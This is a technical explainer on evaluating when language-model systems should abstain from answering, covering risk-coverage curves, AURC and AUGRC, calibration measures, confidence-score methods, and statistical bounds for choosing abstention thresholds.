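Drawing the curve requires a draft answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the system would normally decline. In this invented example, a system has drafted ten answers, six right and four wrong. The table lists them from most to least confident. With each row, the threshold drops just enough to accept one more answer.

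| Coverage | Answer added | Wrong answers so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 70% | wrong | 2 | 28.6% |
| 80% | right | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 3 | 33.3% |
| 100% | wrong | 4 | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the curve. Risk usually rises with coverage but can fall, as it does between 40% and 60% coverage, where the system adds two right answers. Any other way of scoring the same ten answers would give a curve that also ends at 40% risk, because full coverage includes all ten answers regardless of their order.

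If one system's curve lies below another's at every coverage level, that system is better for any error penalty. If the curves cross, the better system depends on how many questions the operator wants answered.

Selective risk is an average, so it can make a threshold look better than it is. With an error penalty of 3, an answer is worth giving if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. At 60% coverage, 83% of the answers are right, but the three answers added after 30% coverage include one error. Those three gain 2 points and lose 3, so the system's score falls from 3 points at 30% coverage to 2 at 60%.

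Tied scores leave gaps in the curve, because no threshold can separate answers with the same score. The answers to the 100 questions in the first section had only four different scores, so they give only four points on the curve. A model that either answers or says "I don't know", without giving a score, gives only one point.

### The area under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarising the curve by the area under it, or AURC. For n answers, this is the average selective risk over the n coverage levels:

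AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n,

where Rₖ is the selective risk when the system gives its k most confident answers. The ten risks in the table add up to about 1.886, so the AURC is about 0.189. Lower is better. With the answers in random order, it would be 0.4 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

Some researchers calculate the area slightly differently. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, joins the points with straight lines, which would give about 0.169 here. The difference is negligible with thousands of questions but matters with a few dozen.

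Because four of these ten answers are wrong, no confidence score could bring their AURC to zero. The best possible order puts the six right answers first. Risk is then zero up to 60% coverage and rises through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, for an AURC of about 0.113. Subtracting this from the actual value gives the excess AURC, which is about 0.076. For a large test set with overall error rate r, Geifman and colleagues approximate the best possible value as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). On 10,000 images, the approximation gave 0.04800 and the exact sum was 0.04802. Ten answers are too few for the approximation to be accurate, and it gives 0.094 instead of 0.113.

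The subtraction in excess AURC is meant to leave a measure of only ranking. When two confidence scores rank the same answers, it lowers both results by the same amount, so it can't change which score is better. It matters only when the models differ in accuracy, and then it doesn't fully remove the effect of that difference. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of two models that assign the same confidence to every answer, so neither has any ability to rank. The model with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.318, and the one with 80% accuracy has 0.178.

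### Fixing the risk or fixing the coverage

An operator runs a system at only one point on the curve, so the figure for that point may be more useful than an average over all points.

Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping selective risk within a limit. It suits an organisation that has decided what error rate it can tolerate and wants to know how much work the system can do. In the ten-answer example, coverage is 60% at a risk limit of 20% and 80% at a limit of 25%.

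Risk at a fixed coverage suits an organisation with a limited number of people to handle declined questions. If a help desk's staff can take one question in five, the system has to answer the other four, and the manager needs to know the risk at 80% coverage, which is 25% in the example.

These figures can rank systems differently from AURC. Galil and colleagues compared 523 image classifiers, among them EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. Yet EfficientNet's accuracy did not exceed 95% at any threshold, while ViT's did at every coverage below 50%. Of the two, an operator who needed accuracy above 95% could use only ViT, despite its worse AURC.

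*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports coverage, the share of questions answered, at two fixed accuracy levels for BERT, an early language model, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56.1% of the questions using a confidence score trained for the purpose, and 48.2% using the model's own probabilities. At 90% accuracy, coverage fell to 29.4% and 21.1% respectively. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 66.6% coverage at 90% accuracy, so the system produced many correct answers that neither score reliably separated from the wrong ones.

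*SpanUQ* (2026) assigns confidence scores to short pieces of generated text instead of whole answers. People judged 18.6% of the pieces to contain factual errors. Removing the 20% with the lowest confidence cut the error rate among the rest to 10.5%, so an error limit of about 10% corresponds to roughly 80% coverage.

### The weight of a few confident errors

AURC depends heavily on the answers with the highest confidence. Among ten answers, an error in the most confident one adds 0.293 to the AURC, and an error in the least confident one adds 0.010. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. In a very large sample, an error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an answer in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for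 one at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this weighting can reward a worse system. Two more invented systems illustrate the problem. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the ranking column gives the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence. This share is called the AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination.

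| System | Answers, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong, six right, three wrong | 60% | 75% | 0.358 | 0.140 |
| B | right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong | 50% | 68% | 0.336 | 0.205 |

System A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but system B has the better AURC because A's most confident answer is wrong. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this among image classifiers. Most of the confident errors responsible were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Question sets have the same weakness. A model that is rightly confident about one of SimpleQA's flawed questions may be penalized heavily because the answer key is wrong.

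Their replacement, the AUGRC in the last column, uses a different kind of risk. Selective risk divides the wrong answers by the number of answers given. Generalised risk divides them by the number of all questions, so in the first table it rises from 0% to 40% and never falls. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. With a for accuracy at full coverage, it equals

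AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The first term is what ranking mistakes add, and the second is the value for a perfect ranking. In the original ten-answer example, 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.833 and the AUGRC is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. (Averaging the ten generalised risks directly gives 0.14.) The weight of an error now falls linearly from the most confident answer to the least confident, instead of rising steeply for the most confident answers.

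The AUGRC also has a direct link to the penalised score. At any coverage, the score with error penalty L is coverage − (1 + L) × generalised risk. Averaged over all coverage levels, this becomes

½ − (1 + L) × AUGRC.

For systems tested on the same questions, ranking by AUGRC therefore gives the same order as ranking by average penalised score, whatever the penalty. Ranking by AURC can give a different order.

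The choice of measure can change practical conclusions. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures, and the top three scores differed on five of the six datasets. Some language-model papers now report AUGRC, including *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend AURC in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, arguing that confident answers deserve more weight because they stay in the selected set as the threshold rises. That is true, but AUGRC already accounts for it by counting the most confident answer at every coverage level and the least confident only at full coverage. AURC adds further weight by dividing by the small number of answers given at low coverage. This suits an operator who expects to answer few questions and cares about the error rate among those answers. At 10% coverage,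 system A would give one answer, which would be wrong. Such an operator could also calculate either area over only the relevant range of coverage, as Galil and colleagues and Traub and colleagues both suggest.

Neither AURC nor AUGRC distinguishes a harmless error from a dangerous one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, prove that swapping the positions of a minor error and a serious one leaves a system's AURC unchanged. The proof applies to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, so it covers AUGRC too. Their alternative gives each question its own error penalty and averages the resulting score over all coverage levels. On answerable questions with equal penalties, it would rank systems in the same order as AUGRC. The penalties are hard to set. Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions four at a time and pick those where an error would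 do the most and the least harm. On 1,500 questions, the resulting order correlated at 0.71 with the judgments of 25 people, which is clear but far from complete agreement.

### Whether the deployed threshold was well chosen

A system can have an excellent risk-coverage curve and still perform badly in use, because the curve includes every possible threshold but the operator has to pick one in advance.

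*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidence score that gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong answer 0.25. Its ranking is perfect, so its excess AURC is zero, but the system never answers if the task requires 90% confidence. The paper's measure sets the threshold from the penalties for each kind of mistake and scores the resulting decisions. This system scores a perfect 1 when the threshold is 50% and 0.9 when it is 90%. The loss is small because, at a 90% threshold, withholding a correct answer is penalized only a ninth as much as giving a wrong one.

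Target calibration error measures how far a system misses the error rate its operator asked for. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a target error rate α, such as 10%.
2. On one set of questions with known answers, find the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping selective risk at or below α.
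3. Apply that threshold to a separate test set and record the selective risk, R(α).
4. Repeat for other targets, here from 5% to 30%, and average the absolute difference |R(α) − α|.

If a system with a 10% target makes errors in 16% of its answers, that target contributes 0.06 to the average.

Phillips and colleagues tested small open models on general and medical questions. For Qwen3-4B on trivia, the confidence score with the best excess AURC, 0.046, missed its targets by 7.7 percentage points on average. Another score had a worse excess AURC, 0.094, but missed by 4.5 points. These estimates are rough because the study used about 150 questions to set the threshold and about 150 to test it. The standard deviation of the 7.7-point figure across resamples was 3.2 points, as large as the difference between the two average misses.

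The measure can also mislead in two ways. It scores an error rate 5 points below the target the same as one 5 points above, although only the second exceeds what users were promised. When a system answers nothing, Phillips and colleagues use the error rate it would have had if it had answered everything. For Gemma 3 4B on medical questions, six of seven confidence scores have the same target calibration error, 0.657. The model gets 82.7% of those questions wrong, and subtracting the average target of 17.5% leaves about 65%, so the six systems apparently declined everything at nearly every target. They gave few or no wrong answers but received a very bad score. Reporting coverage and whether each error rate was above or below its target would avoid both problems. Meeting the target on one test set also doesn't guarantee meeting it on future questions; that guarantee requires the statistical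 bounds covered under choosing a threshold from held-out data.

### Resampling the questions

All these measures would change somewhat with a different sample of questions. Researchers usually estimate how much with the bootstrap. The researcher draws 1,000 questions at random from a test set of 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After doing this many times, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

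To compare two systems, the researcher should score both on the same resampled questions and calculate the difference for each resample. Some questions are hard for every system, and pairing removes much of the variation they cause. Kamath and colleagues did this with 1,000 resamples for two of their confidence methods. The AURCs differed by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.69, so the difference was small but unlikely to come from the choice of questions.

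Bootstrap intervals are least reliable at low coverage, where a few answers determine the risk. At 5% coverage of 1,000 questions, the system gives 50 answers. If all 50 are right and the next ones in the ranking are too, nearly every resample will have a risk of zero, and the estimate will look certain. Yet a system with a true error rate of 6% would get 50 answers in a row right about once in 22 attempts. At the most cautious thresholds, the counts of answers and errors are more informative than a percentage.

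## Confidence scores that decide which answers to withhold

A system needs a confidence score for each draft answer before it can apply a threshold. The score usually comes from one of five sources: the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's check of its own answer, a confidence level included in the model's output, agreement among repeated answers, or the network's activations. These sources differ in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

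### Three measures of a confidence score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Zero is best. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins.

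The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Tied pairs count half, so confidence scores that rank answers no better than chance have an AUROC of 0.5.

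The table applies the three measures to ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, with three different ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% to five (four right), 40% to five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% to the six right, 90% to the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The constant 60%, like the constant 72% in the first section, is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention. The inflated scores in the last row have the worst ECE and Brier score, yet only they separate every right answer from every wrong one. If an operator treated these scores as actual probabilities and set a threshold of 75%, the system would answer all ten questions. An operator who had first tested the system on questions with known answers would set the threshold at 95%, and the system would give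 only the six right answers.

Luo and colleagues note that if scores are perfectly calibrated, an operator can keep the error rate below 20% by setting the threshold at 80%, without any fitting.

The Brier score equals a calibration error minus resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. It is 0 for the constant score in the table, 0.04 for the middle row and 0.24 for the inflated scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this split to compare stated confidence, agreement among answers and a signal from inside the model. The three signals had nearly equal ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, and would have looked interchangeable by ECE alone, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.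 The comparison is not exact because the signals covered somewhat different sets of questions.

### Rescaling and why it leaves the ranking alone

Rescaling methods correct inflated scores with a formula fitted on held-out questions, which are questions with known answers that the developer has set aside. Two common methods work on the log-odds of a score, ln(c / (1 − c)) for confidence c. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature. Logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling, multiplies them by a number a and adds a number b. Both then convert the result back to a probability.

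With T = 2, the inflated scores of 99% and 90% become 91% and 75%. Temperature scaling alone can't lower a score from above 50% to below it, so the wrong answers in the example would still look likely to be right. Logistic rescaling can, and with a = 2 and b = −6.8 it changes the original 99% and 90% to 92% and 8%.

In both cases, rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers' scores, provided T and a are positive, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same.

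When a model chooses among three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the more confident answer, though it never changes which option the model picks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the raw numbers for all the options, called logits, before converting them to probabilities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three options. At a temperature (T) of 1, the confidence is 57.6% on one question and 51.2% on another. At T = 3, it is 41.1% and 42.8%, so the order has reversed. According to the 2025 paper, such reversals should affect few questions.

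Rescaling often corrects calibration very well. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% with a single temperature. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) took a model trained on human feedback and largely corrected its calibration on three different tests by setting T = 2.5.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows that rescaling confidence scores can greatly reduce their calibration error but leave their AUROC low. Four models stated their confidence in words, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.27. The researchers rescaled the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, and the ECEs fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC of stated confidence was still only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the study's main confidence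 score.

### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Four tokens at 90% each give 66%, and eight give 43%, so long answers score lower even when the model is just as sure of each token. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting the result back to a probability removes this effect, giving 90% in both cases. Another score is the lowest probability of any token in the answer.

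These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but the developer has to make them available. They typically fail because they don't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model may put all its probability on these three versions of the same answer, yet give each one a low probability.

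The performance of confidence scores varies widely. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.841 for a token-probability score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On the same dataset, Phillips and colleagues found that the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.783 for the small model Ministral 8B but 0.504, no better than chance, for Gemma 3 4B, another small model.

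### Asking the model to check its answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called P(True). The model first answers a question. In a new prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, it is then asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to option A. Computing it takes one short extra pass through the model and again requires access to probabilities.

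A model has more difficulty judging its own answers than someone else's, because it tends to rate its own errors as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores in Kadavath and colleagues' tests were near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped clearly on short-answer tasks and less on long-answer tasks.

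In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether this check is worth the extra pass, using five open models and two multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows how many questions the strongest model, Qwen-7B, could answer with an error rate of at most 10%.

| Confidence score | Extra pass | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
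|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | No | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Self-check | Yes | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Total log-probability | No | 33.4% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check raised the share of questions the system could answer at this error rate from almost none to nearly half. The total log-probability, without averaging over length, achieved much of that gain without a self-check, reaching 33.4% coverage. The total also selects some different answers, so its result reflects accuracy as well as ranking. On TruthfulQA, the self-check gave no usable coverage. A model that has learned a common misconception may well rate it as correct during the self-check, although Phalod treats this as only a possible explanation because the datasets differ in other ways.

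In the same experiment, replacing the average log-probability with the self-check improved Qwen-7B's discrimination on ARC-Challenge (AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886) but worsened its calibration (ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.239). Temperature scaling of the average log-probability left its AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.550.

In some other models, the self-check did worse than chance. With TinyLlama-1.1B on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.363, so a system using it would tend to withhold right answers and give wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen-7B, had an AUROC below 0.5 on both datasets with the default prompt. Changing the opening sentence of the checking prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

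### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model, including those whose developers hide the probabilities.

The confidence scores that models state are usually too high and too similar. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Most answers are then tied or nearly tied, and rescaling cannot separate tied answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, though the gap depended on the task. Some replies contained no confidence score that a program could read.

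Larger models give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. More reasoning effort generally improved the scores. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better, and several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated confidence. An operator therefore can't infer the quality of a model's stated confidence from its accuracy or release date. There is also no standard way to ask a model for its confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that in earlier comparisons the prompt had a large effect and no method was always best.

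### Agreement among repeated answers

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If ten attempts give ten different dates, the model is probably guessing. The simplest score, self-consistency, is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer.

Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy handles differences in wording. It has three steps:

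1. Sample several answers to the question, ten in their main tests.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where each p is the share of answers in one group.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, semantic entropy can be calculated from the share of sampled answers that have each meaning. The standard version weights the answers by probability instead. In both versions, low entropy counts as high confidence. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split between two meanings gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30 when each answer counts equally.

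Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). However, grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. A model asked when a television company launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method scored the model as uncertain because it put these answers in separate groups.

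The main drawback is the extra computation, since ten samples require ten times as much generation, plus the comparisons. The extra samples may add little. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B, the lowest token probability from a single answer scored 0.76 on a 0-to-1 measure of decision quality. Self-consistency with five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy with five scored 0.75.

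### Errors the model repeats

Agreement measures how much a model's answers vary, which is a good guide to correctness only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. If the model has learned a false fact, it may give the same wrong answer ten times. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a fact it has learned correctly. More samples don't help, because they repeat the error. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors and does not help with systematic ones.

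In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested how well several scores separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models and two question sets.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
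|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy drops from being one of the best scores to performing at about chance or worse. It can fall below 0.5 because these errors, by definition, show no variation, while some correct answers do.

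In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about the same number of repeated errors or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second model and combined probes on both models' activations. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

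### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates the probability that its answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of questions on which the developer has marked the model's answers right or wrong. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why a probe's estimate can be more reliable than the confidence the model states when asked. The activations contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but the stated confidence followed an almost unrelated pattern in the network.

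Confidence scores most often fail when the kind of question changes. Kadavath and colleagues trained a whole model, rather than a separate probe, to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, where it gave low scores to nearly everything. Including that task in the training raised the AUROC on it to 0.853.

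Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe could catch errors that entropy misses. They used TriviaQA, BioASQ (a biomedical set) and MedicalQA (a harder medical set). Their probe reads the activations just before the model starts to answer, and a logistic regression combines its output with the entropy score. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
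| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy helped Qwen because many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe gave those answers different scores. For Llama and Ministral, adding the probe made the ranking worse. Averaged over the four models, the combination raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. These differences are small for test sets of about 150 questions. The probe more consistently improved entropy scores that take less compute.

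AUROC doesn't capture everything that matters here. For Ministral on BioASQ, the combination had a slightly lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone (0.791 against 0.811) but a better excess AURC (0.114 against 0.132). The combination therefore placed fewer errors among the most confident answers. With the entropy scores alone, the system could reach an error rate below 15% only by answering very few questions.

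### The ACUTE protocol

Subramani and colleagues' ACUTE protocol is a more elaborate probe. The basic version trains a random forest of 500 decision trees to predict whether an answer is right from the answer's token probability and the activations at one layer, averaged over all the answer's tokens. Other versions combine summaries of every layer.

Their utility measure, EURO, checks whether the scores lead to good decisions at the break-even threshold t:

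EURO = [(1 − t) × right answers given + t × wrong answers withheld] / [(1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers].

At a given t, EURO and the penalised score with L = t / (1 − t) rank confidence scores for the same answers in the same order. AUC-EURO is the average of EURO over all values of t.

The researchers tested six models on exam questions (MMLU), calls to software tools (APIGen) and summaries of scientific papers (SciTLDR). The table gives average AUC-EURO, with the best rescaling method and the best version of ACUTE for each task.

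| Confidence score | MMLU | APIGen | SciTLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Rescaled token probability | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

As a baseline for these figures, a constant score of 50% gets 0.75 when half the answers are right, even though it can't rank them. Rescaling accounts for most of the improvement over raw token probability, and ACUTE adds almost nothing to rescaling on SciTLDR. The gain from activations is clearest on APIGen, where most versions of ACUTE trained on 25 examples did better with one Gemma model than the rescaling methods did with 1,000. Running ACUTE took 0.00007 seconds per answer on a larger model that needed almost 16 seconds to write one.

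On MMLU, the benefit was greatest where errors were heavily penalized. For thresholds of two thirds and above, average EURO was 0.54 for token probability, 0.74 after rescaling and 0.80 for ACUTE. For thresholds below one third, token probability already scored 0.90 and ACUTE scored 0.91.

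## Choosing a threshold from held-out data

If scores were perfectly calibrated, an operator could take the threshold directly from the break-even rule, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also uses. Few scores are that well calibrated, so an operator can instead test the system on held-out questions and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable error rate.

### The basic procedure

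The operator first settles on a model, a prompt, a confidence score and the highest acceptable selective risk, such as 10%. The remaining steps are:

1. Collect questions like those users will ask, with known answers, and divide them at random into a selection set and a test set.
2. Have the system draft an answer to every question in the selection set. Grade each answer and record its confidence score.
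3. Sort the answers by confidence and calculate the coverage and selective risk at every possible threshold.
4. Among the thresholds that meet the risk target, take the one with the highest coverage.
5. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the test set, and report the coverage and selective risk found there.

An operator who has set an error penalty instead of a risk target can choose the threshold with the highest penalised score in step 4.

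With a 10% target, the threshold chosen on the 100 invented questions in the first section would accept 60 answers, 6 of them wrong. The observed risk is exactly 10%, but the system may well do worse on new questions.

### Why the observed error is too low

The error rate in a sample varies by chance. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 answers and its true selective risk is 12%. More than one time in five, the sample will contain 20 errors or fewer, and the threshold will appear to meet a 10% target. The operator compares dozens or hundreds of thresholds and takes the most permissive one that passes, which favours thresholds that pass by luck. The observed risk at the chosen threshold therefore tends to be lower than the true risk.

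The test set in step 5 corrects this, provided the operator uses it only once. If the operator dislikes the result, adjusts the threshold and tests again on the same questions, the test set becomes a second selection set.

### An upper bound on the error

Even an unbiased estimate can be too low. To promise users a maximum error rate, the operator needs an upper bound that allows for chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n accepted answers are wrong, the bound b is the error rate at which a sample would contain k errors or fewer with probability only δ:

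sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n. The operator picks δ, the accepted chance that the bound is too low. Setting δ to 5% gives a 95% upper bound.

With 10 errors in 200 accepted answers, the observed risk is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%. For the 6 errors in 60 above, the upper bound is about 19%, nearly twice the target. Hoeffding's simpler formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed risk. It is valid but looser, and gives an upper bound of 13.7% for 10 errors in 200.

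If none of the accepted answers is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying a 1% error rate requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 299. The table shows how many accepted answers the operator needs for a 95% bound at three target error rates.

| Errors found | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

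Declined questions don't count towards these numbers. If the threshold accepts 40% of answers, the operator needs about 750 graded questions to get 299 accepted ones, and a single error among them misses the 1% target.

### Correcting for many thresholds

The bound is valid for a single threshold fixed before anyone sees the grades. If an operator calculates 95% bounds for ten thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low may be as high as 50%.

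The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and an overall δ of 5%, each bound uses 0.5%. The bound for 10 errors in 200 then rises from about 8% to about 10%, and certifying a 1% error rate takes 528 error-free accepted answers instead of 299.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a less conservative method called fixed-sequence testing. The operator tests the thresholds in a preset order, usually from strictest to most permissive, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target. Each test can use the full δ because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same idea to lists of recommendations, starting with lists short enough to be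 sure of meeting the target and lengthening them step by step.

The strictest thresholds accept very few of a language model's answers. At a 5% target, no threshold that accepts fewer than 59 answers can pass, so a sequence that began with one of these would stop at once. The operator must start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, or use several starting points and divide δ among them, as *Learn then Test* also allows.

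A third option is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and calculate the bound on another. Only one threshold is tested on the second set, so no correction is necessary. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses this method for a system with two thresholds and two error limits, and divides δ only between the limits. However, the questions used to choose the threshold can't contribute to the bound.

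### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses binary search to limit how many thresholds it tests. It sorts the questions by confidence and calculates the bound at the middle threshold. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a more permissive threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. With 5,000 questions, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound uses δ/13.

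The search assumes that risk rises steadily with coverage, but the ten-answer example in the section on risk-coverage curves showed that risk can also fall as coverage rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that the search may therefore end at a threshold that misses the target. The algorithm outputs the final bound, so an operator who reads it will notice the miss. A subtler problem is that dividing δ by 13 is strictly valid only for 13 thresholds fixed in advance, while the search sets each threshold after the first using earlier results.

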